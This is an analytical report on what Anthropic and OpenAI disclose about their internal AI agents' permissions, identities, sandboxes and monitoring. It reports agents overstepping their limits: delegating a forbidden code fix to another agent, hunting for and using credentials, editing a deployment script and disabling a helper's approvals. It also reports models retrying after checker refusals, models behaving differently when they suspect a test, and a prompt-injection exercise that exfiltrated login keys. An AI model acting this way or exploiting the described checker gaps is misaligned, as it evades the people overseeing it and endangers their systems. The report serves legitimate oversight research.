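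Somebody at Anthropic therefore decides where a new model may first be used. But the fifth disclosure question is mostly about what happens afterwards, when an engineer wants to give an existing agent access to another system, and a review of the model does not necessarily cover that.

Mowshowitz also inferred from the August description of code review that people no longer do most of the internal reviewing. If he is right, review of changes to Anthropic's shared code had become largely automatic within a few months of the April update, so an agent with permission to push code could do more with it, even though the permission itself had not changed. Anthropic may still require human approval for the most sensitive code.

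The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from the report in which agents deleted jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, so at least some agents could work on that cluster.

After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations, Representative Greg Casar led members of Congress in requesting more information. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed unanswered questions, including which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach.

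### Ten controls on model weights

According to the security commentary, the August report lists ten security controls that protect model weights. Anthropic described the same ten in its April update, in a sentence or two each, without mentioning an agent as a user of any of them. The last column below is therefore an inference from how each control works.

| Control | What it does | Effect on an agent |
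| --- | --- | --- |
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive environments | Apply whoever starts the transfer |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights and other sensitive resources | An agent could not be the approver, but might be able to apply |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices | Covers programs that an agent starts on a laptop |
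| Hardware security keys | Require a physical key at login | An agent cannot touch a key, but might use a session that a person has opened |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems containing weights | An agent on an approved device would pass |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | Apply whoever does the writing |
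| Hourly re-authentication | Makes privileged cloud identities authenticate again every hour | Applies if the agent uses a privileged identity |
| Network segmentation | Separates environments of different sensitivity | Applies according to where the agent runs |
| Centralised monitoring | Collects logs and looks for anomalies | Does not limit access |
| Network source policies | Reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations | An agent inside an approved network would pass |

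Anthropic designed several of these controls to prevent theft by outsiders. The network source policies, for instance, are meant to make a stolen token useless on an attacker's own machines. An internal agent may already be on an approved device inside the company's network, using a session that an employee has opened. Hardware keys and device checks would then do little to restrict it. Bandwidth limits and storage restrictions would still apply, as would two-party approval if the agent's request for access triggers it.

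Of the ten controls, two-party approval is probably the most important for agents, but its wording is ambiguous. A "second employee" must approve the request, which suggests the first party is also an employee. If an engineer asks for access to the weights, a colleague agrees, and the engineer then starts an agent in the same session, two people have approved the engineer's access but nobody has separately approved the agent's. Anthropic may well have a rule against this, but the description of the control doesn't include one.

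Hourly re-authentication is the only item on the list that gives a number for how long credentials last, the fourth disclosure question. Anthropic applies it to "privileged cloud identities", a phrase that could include service accounts as well as people. An agent using an engineer's login would lose access within the hour unless the engineer authenticated again, perhaps with a hardware key. A service account usually renews its credential automatically, so an agent using one could keep working all night. In that case the limit would still make a stolen credential less useful, but nobody would have to reconsider whether the agent needs access.

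Anthropic's ten controls target most attackers who aren't backed by a state, along with unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic says the controls are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An agent running on such a person's login would have the same access, and Anthropic uses the word "insiders" for both humans and AI in its security roadmap. By that reading, the agents closest to the weights are outside the threats that the controls are meant to handle. In the August commentary, Anthropic adds that it believes no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard.

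Redactions make the list harder to assess. In April, Anthropic marked one redaction in the ten descriptions, in the entry for two-party approval, and cited intellectual property as the reason. In August, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls. According to the commentary, the public version does not show which six. The controls may have had more exceptions than before, or Anthropic may only have been more candid about them in the full version. A reader of the August list can't tell whether two-party approval has an unpublished exception, for agents or for anyone else.

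Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, from the public version of its February report. The appendix came just before the one on weight security, but that is weak evidence of what it covered.

Some outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic gave METR all of the redacted text in the pilot report and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR drew on further non-public materials for its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered that section of the February report. It still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR's objections concerned the analysis of automated research, not access controls.

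### What the Mythos 5.2 test measured

The system cards that followed in September relied on the August report for their overall rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, kept the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low, as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report." The account of safeguards behind that rating therefore dates from July.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 along with a sandbox test result. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where models could solve most tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files that testers had placed outside the sandbox. These figures describe how the models behaved in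 the test, not what Anthropic's internal agents can reach.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, or from about 700 of the 1,800 scenarios to about 56. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to mean much. Because most tasks were impossible without escaping, the test created a stronger incentive to escape than ordinary work would. A model that doesn't escape under those conditions is probably less likely to search for credentials when its task doesn't require them.

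Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a related but more restricted model, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the models behaving better when they detect a test.

The result measures how often a model uses access it was not meant to have, not what Anthropic's internal agents are permitted to reach. Testers chose what to leave outside the sandbox, and those credentials may not resemble any that a real agent could find. The measure also combines reading a stray file with using a stray credential, though using the credential could do far more damage at a real company.

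Agents' behaviour can also improve while their permissions expand. In the earlier example, a service account reached 3 systems and an engineer's login reached 40. Suppose a developer replaces a model that breaks out in 39 of 100 tempting situations with one that breaks out in 3.1, and also moves its agents from the service account to the engineer's login. The number of systems exposed per 100 situations, counting repeats, goes from 39 × 3 = 117 to 3.1 × 40 = 124. This measure is crude, since one system may matter more than the other 39 together. But it shows how a developer could publish a twelvefold improvement in behaviour while the overall exposure stayed about the same.

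Anthropic's internal agents may also run on a different model from the one in the card. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what Anthropic calls Model 3, and that the company had a Model 4 in internal use. If the agents were running on Model 4, the 3.1% figure is only indirect evidence about how they behave.

### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's good reputation for detailed system cards comes from their coverage of subjects other than agents' permissions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic provided more information about how its models compare with one another and about contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. Neither finding is evidence that Anthropic discloses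 more than the other two about its agents' permissions.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both leave room for such disclosures. If OpenAI relied on restricted permissions to justify an internal deployment, its published summary of safeguards would be a natural place to explain which permissions it had restricted and for which agents. Google DeepMind's closest counterpart to Anthropic's risk reports would be a published safety case review of an internal deployment.

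Anthropic's clause about access controls is a useful standard for comparing the three companies because it names both a model and a permission that the model lacks.

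## What has Anthropic said about the identities its agents use?

In April 2025 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told Axios that he expected AI employees to start appearing on company networks within a year (*Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, 2025). Each would have its own memories, role in the company, and corporate account and password. He also listed unsolved problems: how to secure such an account, what network access to give it, and who is responsible for what the agent does. He worried that an agent might, partway through a task, hack the system where a company merges and tests new code. A company would punish a person for that, but Clinton asked who is responsible when an agent that has been running for a couple of weeks does it.

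The forecast came true at Anthropic roughly on schedule. In *Secure the Advantage*, an Anthropic webinar from May 2026, Clinton told other security executives that something like a virtual employee already existed inside the company. In July he wrote that agents with their own accounts, working on tasks that last several days, "already operate inside Anthropic and other organizations with tools like Claude Tag." He did not say how many agents or accounts there were.

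That sentence also advertises Claude Tag, which Anthropic had launched less than a month earlier. Much of what the company has published about its agents' identities is in posts that also market its products. In the July post, Clinton states each of his recommended controls twice, first as a requirement for any company's agents and then as a feature of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that does office tasks for an employee. With a few exceptions, neither version describes how Anthropic runs its own agents. Most of what he discloses about Anthropic itself is in examples.

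### A service account or an employee's login

One claim in the July post covers all of Anthropic's agents. Clinton writes that everything the company deploys sits at one of two ends of a spectrum of identities. At one end is a least-privilege service account that "does exactly one thing for the business" and has no human identity attached. He puts the incident-response agent, a ticket-sorting agent, an autonomous code reviewer and Claude Tag at this end. At the other end, an agent uses an employee's credentials, as when someone works in a chat window or runs Cowork on a laptop.

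The delegated identity falls between the two, and Clinton thinks accountability becomes ambiguous there because the person isn't watching. But when an agent uses an employee's credentials, the employee is responsible for whatever it does, under a policy he described in the webinar. He also warned of serious consequences for anyone who used an agent to hack internal systems.

This answers the question he raised in 2025 for about half of the spectrum, but it does not narrow the agent's access. In the earlier notation, the login still carries all of U. An agent on a service account may have narrow access, but its account isn't tied to a named employee. Clinton writes that accepting a risk is for humans with the authority to do so. He does not say whether each service account at Anthropic has a named owner.

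It is also doubtful that every Anthropic agent relies entirely on its own identity or entirely on the user's permissions. In its May post on containment, Anthropic treated the choice as an open question and guessed that the answer might be "a blend of the two." Its products already blend them. Cowork gives its virtual machine a single-session token with narrower access than the user's credentials, and revoking the token leaves the user's own access intact. Claude Tag normally uses its own accounts in a shared channel, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it can use a person's own connections for a task there once that person allows it. If Anthropic's internal versions work the same way, some of its internal agents also combine the two approaches.

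Long tasks also make the distinction less clear. Clinton describes the employee's end as having a person at the keyboard. An engineer who starts an agent at six in the evening and goes home is still accountable for it but isn't watching it.

Claude Tag is an odd example of a single-purpose identity because Anthropic's staff use it for several kinds of work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), they use it to write code, track down product metrics, work through support tickets and find the causes of bugs. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, adds legal review, for which Claude checks marketing copy against the company's Slack, an internal knowledge index and the public web.

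The description might still hold channel by channel. In the version that Anthropic sells, each private channel gets a separate identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. The identity for a private legal channel could be quite narrow, but the shared one probably could not, especially in a company where most conversation is public. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu was asked which parts of Anthropic's culture other companies should copy. She recommended making most Slack channels public, because Claude Tag can then search all of them. Slack counts as one system, but an agent that can search every public channel can read a large part of what the company knows.

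Anthropic has a rule for which identity is recorded as the author of a code change. Clinton explained in the webinar that when an engineer is the main author, an agent's review is in many cases enough to merge the change. When many people have steered Claude, the service account is recorded as the author and a person has to review the change.

The rule is less clear for an engineer who works alone with Claude Code. If she counts as the main author of code that Claude wrote under her login, one agent could write a change and another could approve it. Clinton did not address that case, and Anthropic may handle it differently.

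### The incident-response agent

Clinton describes the incident-response agent more fully than any other. Its job starts with an alert at two in the morning, when someone has to open a Slack channel, find the right people, work out what broke and write it up. The agent has only the three tools already mentioned, which let it read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents.

Clinton's team asks four questions about any proposed agent, and he gives the answers for this one.

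- **What untrusted content does it take in?** None, because it reads only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack.
- **What can it do, and on whose behalf?** Its only writes are new documents and Slack messages. It cannot change permissions or contact outside systems.
- **How much damage could it do?** At worst it would post some mildly sensitive log lines in an incident channel that was already locked down.
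- **Can security staff see what it does?** Every action goes to the company's SIEM, the central system where security staff search logs and receive alerts.

The first answer is the weakest. Clinton defines untrusted content as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. Production logs often record text that outsiders sent, such as part of a failed request, unless the company strips it out. He notes that Anthropic's logs contain no personal information, which suggests some filtering, but a filter that removes names and addresses may not remove an attacker's instructions.

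Slack can also contain malicious instructions. Clinton acknowledges that an insider or a compromised account could plant them there, and in February 2026 Anthropic staff did so by accident. They posted a malicious prompt from a security exercise in internal Slack so that colleagues could discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a canary, a distinctive string of text that would show if an agent had picked the prompt up.

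The assessment's more interesting failure was the November 2025 incident, in which the agent, newly upgraded to Opus 4.5, got a second agent to write a fix. The first agent had completed its assignment by finding the cause in a stack trace, a record of which lines of code were running when a program failed. No engineer had arrived yet, and according to logs that staff read later, it then considered whether it could fix the problem itself. It had no permission to change code, but it could post in Slack, where an internal coding agent related to Claude Tag took requests. The coding agent submitted its fix as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for a person's review.

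In July, Clinton presented this as evidence that the controls worked, and they did. By his estimate, the worst that the new behaviour could add was a proposed code change containing a line from a production log. He was harder on himself in a later post, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, where he wrote that he "had to learn the hard way" that an agent's boundaries have to include its access to other agents.

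### What an agent can get others to do

The lesson can be put in the notation used earlier. Let G(A) be the permissions of agent A. Let M(A) be the set containing A and every agent that A can reach by message, directly or through a chain of other agents. Then the most that A could bring about is

R(A) = the union of G(B) for every agent B in M(A).

This is an upper limit, because an agent can refuse a request and may have instructions that rule it out. G depends on what the systems allow, not on how the agent behaves.

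Suppose an agent has 3 permissions of its own and can post in a Slack workspace where 20 other agents take requests, each with 3 permissions that no other agent has. R then has 63 entries. If another team adds one more agent of the same kind, R grows to 66, even though nobody has changed the first agent's settings. A security team that approved the first agent in January would have no reason to review it again.

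In the November case, permission to post in Slack let the agent write messages and, through them, ask other agents in Slack for anything they would do. The request went no further because the coding agent could only submit changes for review, not put them into production. A disclosure that an agent has three permissions is therefore specific and useful, but it leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the possible damage, including which other agents it can message and what those agents can do.

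Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other after the November incident, and Clinton writes that communication between agents on Slack is now the norm there. He wants agents to coordinate in the same channels as people, with every message logged. He calls this keeping a human "on the loop", meaning that someone can watch and step in but doesn't have to approve each step. In the November incident, nobody was in the channel to watch at two in the morning, and production was protected by a person who had to approve the change.

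An agent can also obtain information from a system it cannot access directly. Todorova describes an Anthropic employee who asked Claude to find every sales representative whose customers had requested a certain feature. The product-feedback hub blocked Claude's direct access, so Claude collected the hub's items from Slack messages that mentioned them. Nothing in her account suggests that this was improper, since Claude had access to those messages. But a statement that the hub was closed to Claude would have been true and still led readers to conclude, wrongly, that Claude could not obtain any of its items.

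### The coding agent and its temporary machines

The coding agent in that incident is part of the internal system that by July was writing more than half of the code submitted for review. Some people cite a figure of 65%, but Wu told Willison that it covers only the product engineering team.

In the post on software development, Clinton says that Claude writes about 80% of all merged code and that more than half of all code comes through the internal Claude Tag. That leaves less than 30% for every other way of using Claude, including Claude Code on an engineer's login. If the internal Claude Tag always uses a service account, then agents with borrowed credentials write at most about 30% of Anthropic's code. This ceiling is rough because the two measures may not match exactly, and it doesn't cover work other than code.

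Clinton gives two main reasons why Anthropic can safely let an agent write so much. The first is that all of this work happens in temporary virtual machines, separate from the company's production keys and accounts. In the webinar he added that the machines are in completely separate cloud accounts. This should help even if the agent escapes its virtual machine, because it would land in an account with no production systems. Engineers now also do their own coding on remote virtual machines, where agents can send traffic only to an approved list of destinations.

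"Production" usually means the systems that serve customers, but some of an AI developer's most sensitive systems are on the clusters that train models and run research. Clinton does not say whether the coding agent can reach those systems.

His second reason is "a human review before anything lands." Other accounts from the same summer are hard to reconcile with this. Wu told Willison that a person always reviews changes to the core of Claude Code, but that Claude alone reviews many changes to its outer layers. Anthropic made this shift gradually, handing over a set of files once the automated reviewer was catching every problem in them. Clinton himself writes in the post on software development that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code," and that people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

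The statements would be consistent if human review always applied to the coding agent's changes and automatic approval applied only to changes by engineers. That would match the rule from the webinar, but it is a strained reading because Wu was describing a team that gets 65% of its changes from the internal Claude Tag, and she said the aim was a world where humans don't need to be in the loop. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion from the August risk report. If some of the coding agent's changes now merge without a person reading them, that code no longer gets the check that mattered in November 2025.

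### Agents with an engineer's access

The incident-response agent is a poor guide to how much access Anthropic's agents usually have. In its May post on containment, Anthropic called it routine for agents to have enough access to take down an internal service, and explained why it accepted this. It splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with every new capability and permission. As agents become able to do a whole team's work, the company also loses more by restricting them. Anthropic concluded that it should grant the access and try to cap the damage with sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing traffic.

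Anthropic did not say which agents have this access or under which identity. An agent using an engineer's login would automatically have this access if the engineer did.

The security exercise behind that malicious prompt shows the risk of letting an agent use an employee's credentials. An Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's login keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the safeguards built into the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the folder out of the agent's reach.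 Anthropic does not say in the post whether employees' machines now have either protection.

Agents have also overstepped without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of such cases. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database. A third hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens to use. These agents were trying to finish their tasks, and they could get that far because of the access engineers had.

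Auto mode is Anthropic's main safeguard at this end of the spectrum. Claude Code used to ask the user before each risky step, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. In auto mode, a second model checks risky commands before they run and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic has used auto mode internally since January 2026, and Wu said that almost everyone at the company uses it.

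The company tested the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped during employees' sessions. The checker missed 17% of them, or about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

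Under this system, an agent's effective permissions depend on what the employee has just typed. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, told Willison that the checker allows Claude to push code to GitHub if the user asks for it, and blocks the push if the user tells Claude not to. The checker can also let a network request out of the sandbox if it makes sense for the task. So S, the set of systems that the sandbox allows, can change from minute to minute based on a model's judgement. The default rules do block an agent from editing its own permission settings.

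### Fewer accounts with standing access

Anthropic published its broadest statement about permissions, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), on August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The statement describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, partly because internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the company's access controls and monitoring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work.

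Anthropic's first listed result is that fewer employee and automated accounts have standing access to any system holding model weights or customer data. Computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic uses auto mode's checker as the blocking classifier on some of its most autonomous agents.

This statement directly addresses standing access and is one of the few that explicitly cover automated accounts, but it is general. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts lost access or how many kept it. "Automated accounts" includes backup scripts and monitoring tools as well as agents, so the company could have made the whole reduction without changing any agent's access. An account that loses standing access may also still be able to get temporary access on request.

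Anthropic also wrote in the post that it was still building controls to keep its employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than those it had just described. At the end of August, then, an employee could apparently still do that by mistake.

### The six questions

Anthropic's answers differ so much between agents that a single grade for the company would be misleading. The table instead grades its answers for the two agents Clinton describes and for agents that run on employees' logins. These grades are based only on statements about Anthropic's own practice.

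| Question | Incident-response agent | Internal coding agent | Agents on employees' logins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose identity? | Specific: its own service account | Specific: a service account, at least when many people steer it | Specific: the employee's |
| How much narrower than the employee's? | Specific list of permissions, but no comparison with an employee's | Silent, apart from production | General: same login, with a sandbox or checker for the most autonomous uses |
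| Which systems are closed? | Specific: all but three, though it can message other agents | Specific for production keys and accounts, silent on weights and training | Silent |
| How long do credentials last? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who can widen access? | Specific that the agent cannot, silent on who can | Silent | General: the employee's request counts, subject to the checker |
| Do logs tell agent from person? | Specific: every action goes to the SIEM under its own account | Specific: Claude appears as author of shared work | General: Anthropic logs every agent action |

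Anthropic is clearest about logging. Clinton writes that every tool call, automated approval and message between agents goes to the SIEM, so that staff can attribute any decision afterwards. When an agent uses an employee's login, Anthropic's own record of the session probably identifies the agent, but a database or cloud service that the agent enters may record only the employee.

Clinton and Anthropic's product post on agent identity differ on how much to narrow an agent's permissions. Clinton's rule is to grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task, and to expand access only after watching how a small group uses it. The post, which draws on the company's experience of running Claude Tag internally, reports that teams get the most out of Claude when they grant it generous access from the start. Outsiders can't tell which approach better describes the access given to the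 shared identity in Anthropic's own Slack.

Clinton describes a review process for new agents but doesn't say who gives final approval. In Anthropic's security review of new software projects, Claude assesses each project's design, and the team can approve its own launch if Claude rates the risk as low enough. If new agents go through the same review, which Clinton doesn't specify, a team could sometimes approve its own agent based on Claude's rating. He says that compliance staff with no engineering background have built their own agents on an internal platform, including one that continually searches Slack for news about more than 100 risks the company tracks. That agent's permission to read Slack could have come from an administrator, the platform's default settings or the person who built it.

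Anthropic does not state in these posts how long an agent's credentials last. Its controls on model weights include hourly re-authentication, but it is unclear whether this applies to any of these agents. The coding agent's machines are temporary, but a service account's key can outlast thousands of them. Anthropic plans to add credentials for Claude Tag customers that a user grants for a single sensitive action, but it had not released them as of June.

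## What has OpenAI said about the access of its coding and data agents?

OpenAI has published lines from the settings files for Codex, the coding agent its employees use. These lines include individual commands and web addresses, whereas Clinton describes Anthropic's agents in prose. Most of the lines set the limits of Codex's sandbox. OpenAI gives much less detail about whose permissions Codex has inside the sandbox.

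Those permissions matter a lot because Codex use inside OpenAI was "nearly universal" and had largely replaced ChatGPT for work, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly output that the median researcher got from the two tools grew more than 50-fold. For the median employee in a legal role, it grew 13-fold. A lawyer and a researcher can access very different systems, so if Codex takes on its user's permissions, what it can access depends on who is using it.

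### The settings on employees' computers

OpenAI (2026) described its internal Codex set-up on May 8 in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company permits two sandbox modes, "read-only" and "workspace-write". In workspace-write mode, Codex can change files in its working folder and any others listed in the settings, such as a development folder in the employee's home directory. Wiesen describes another mode that customers can choose, Full Access, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. In that mode, Codex runs every command without approval or restrictions. OpenAI's permitted modes don't include Full Access, so an employee with these settings shouldn't be able to switch the sandbox off.

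Both permitted modes limit writing more than reading. According to Wiesen, the product's default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the computer. OpenAI may have restricted reading further for its own staff, but the sample settings contain no such rule. If Codex reads a file of login keys, as Claude did in Anthropic's security exercise, the network limits have to stop the keys from being sent off the computer.

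A proxy enforces those limits by letting Codex connect to expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text, and allows Microsoft's login page and every address ending in openai.com. The openai.com entry covers the company's public forum as well as any internal tools hosted under that name, so the list doesn't show which internal systems Codex can reach. Web searches use copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, not the live sites.

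When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, the employee can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. OpenAI also uses Auto-review, in which a second model receives the planned action and some recent context. It can approve low-risk actions without interrupting anyone, and high-risk ones if it assesses the user's authorisation as sufficient. As with Anthropic's auto mode, what the agent is allowed to do can therefore change during a session without an administrator's involvement.

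How well Auto-review works depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in workplace tasks just after Auto-review had refused a request. At its highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

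The most informative settings are the command rules, which OpenAI uses to let Codex run common, harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval. The rules can also block dangerous commands or require approval for them. One of the two sample rules lets Codex view and list pull requests on GitHub. The other lets it inspect Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across a cluster of machines, with the commands "get", "describe" and "logs".

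Tools like these normally act under whichever login the employee has set up on the computer, so what "get" returns depends on that employee's account. The results can include passwords and keys stored in Kubernetes. If an engineer has broad rights on a production cluster, their agent could read those secrets under a rule meant for debugging. OpenAI may well prevent this by restricting employees' Kubernetes accounts more tightly, which would be a limit on U, the employee's own permissions.

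The simple formula for borrowed credentials, U ∩ S, needs an extra term here. Let C be what the pre-approved commands can reach outside the sandbox, and let ∪ mean that two sets are joined together. Before anyone approves anything, Codex can reach

U ∩ (S ∪ C).

For example, an engineer might be able to open 40 systems, 5 of them from inside the sandbox. If the rules add GitHub and one cluster, the agent starts with access to 7. Each approval can add more, up to all 40.

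Employees cannot override the settings that OpenAI calls requirements, which in the samples include the permitted sandbox modes and the network rules. The list of writable folders, the use of Auto-review and the login settings are in an ordinary configuration file. OpenAI could lock those too, and it describes the login as forced, but it is unclear whether an engineer could add a folder to the writable list. OpenAI also tests different configurations by team, user group and environment, so the samples may not match the settings on every employee's computer.

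Codex logs the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of each tool and the connections that the proxy allowed or blocked. If security software on a laptop flags unusual activity by Codex, another internal agent reads that log to find out what the employee had asked for and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI can therefore distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's on the laptop, but GitHub or a cluster may still record only the employee's name.

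The security agent needs to read what many employees have asked Codex to do, and that access is itself sensitive. OpenAI does not describe the agent's identity or say whether the agent can do anything other than read and report.

### Whose login does Codex use?

The May post has a section on identity and credentials, but it describes how Codex signs in to OpenAI's own service. Employees must log in through ChatGPT in the company's workspace, so the workspace's controls apply to their use and its logs record it. The operating system's keyring, its protected store for passwords, holds the credentials for the command-line tool and for connections made through MCP, a standard way of linking models to outside tools.

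This makes a credential harder to steal from a stray file but doesn't limit what the credential allows. In the post, OpenAI does not mention giving the agent a separate identity or only part of the employee's authority. Codex on a laptop most likely uses the employee's credentials, since Wiesen writes that the product "runs with the permissions of a real user by default". However, he is describing what customers get, and OpenAI could run it differently for its own staff.

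Wiesen's account of the Windows version shows how a separate identity differs from narrower permissions. His first prototype ran commands as the user. Windows let a command change a file only if both the user and a special sandbox marker had permission to change it, which is almost literally U ∩ S. Blocking the network was harder, because Windows Firewall couldn't apply a rule to the agent's commands alone while they ran under the user's account.

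OpenAI responded by creating two local accounts for the agent, only one of which the firewall blocks from the network. Codex was still supposed to read as widely as the user, so the installer had to give the new accounts access to many of the user's folders. As a result, the agent could read much the same files as before. The accounts exist only on that computer, so if Codex opens a pull request on GitHub, its access there depends on the GitHub credential it uses.

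### What employees ask Codex to do

The Astra system card has better evidence about the systems that internal coding agents work with. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra generate a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. An automated monitor looked for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

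For the question of access, the four examples that OpenAI published are more useful than the rates.

- An employee wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. The agent found a Slack bot's secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.
- Another asked for emergency changes to go live from a branch that nobody had reviewed. The deployment script accepted only the main branch, so the agent wrote an exception into the script and tried to deploy.
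- A third needed fake users in a test workspace. When the normal route refused, the agent used an administrative connection to put them directly into the database.
- The last asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results when certain conditions were met. The agent gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it.

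The requests came from real sessions, so they are decent evidence that OpenAI's employees use Codex to deploy to production and to set up other agents. The model's actions are weaker evidence because the tool responses were simulated, and a real system might have refused some of those steps.

In the first example, the agent started with the employee's permissions (U) and gained the bot's (G). Its combined access, U ∪ G, may include channels that the employee can't open. Credential searching was one of the few behaviours that the monitor flagged more often for Astra than for its predecessor, although serious flags fell by about half overall.

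Anthropic's incident-response agent cannot change permissions, but the coding agent in OpenAI's simulation set those of a helper agent. OpenAI classed this as misbehaviour because the helper got more permissions than the job required and the coding agent hadn't asked first. Setting up a helper with suitable permissions might not have broken a rule.

### Cloud agents, research clusters and unreleased models

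OpenAI writes that the May settings apply to "local Codex surfaces", meaning the desktop app, the command-line tool and the code editor extension. Codex can also connect to company services through an employee's account. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that outside researchers who took over one such account could open a pull request in OpenAI's main internal code repository.

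That repository is a monorepo, which holds the code for many projects. GitHub grants read access to whole repositories, so an agent that can read one project in a monorepo can read all of them. Other controls, such as mandatory reviews, limit what it can change or merge. Permission for Codex to access one repository might therefore sound narrow but still cover much of a company's software.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what an unreleased model did on remote machines when OpenAI replayed some internal sessions with it. The model logged in to other machines assigned to the employee it was working for but failed to get into colleagues' machines, as one would expect if an agent's access matches the employee's. It also started a second Codex session with a flag that turns off approvals and the sandbox. The May settings should rule this out,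 so either they didn't apply there or the flag had no effect.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, workloads on its research clusters held shared credentials for reading from an internal software store until OpenAI removed the credentials in July. Such shared credentials do not identify an employee or a particular agent.

OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them. The model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and employees could use it widely as a coding agent only after a restricted period. OpenAI paused workloads that didn't meet the new requirements. These steps control who may run the model and when, but they don't determine whose login the model uses.

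By mid-November, OpenAI had also published *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, about agents that keep running after a session ends. It lists agent identity among the controls OpenAI uses for them, along with Codex sandboxing, Auto-review, monitoring tools and trusted services that manage the agents. OpenAI therefore treats identity as a control for at least one class of internal agent, so its absence from the May post doesn't establish the company's position on agents in general.

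### The data agent and pass-through access

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions by finding the right tables, writing database queries and running them. The data platform behind it has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. Employees can use the agent through Slack, a web page, their code editors, Codex or the internal version of ChatGPT.

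Xu and colleagues write that all of the data agent's access is "strictly pass-through", so "users can only query tables they already have permission to access." If an employee lacks permission for a table, the agent tells them so or looks for another source they may use.

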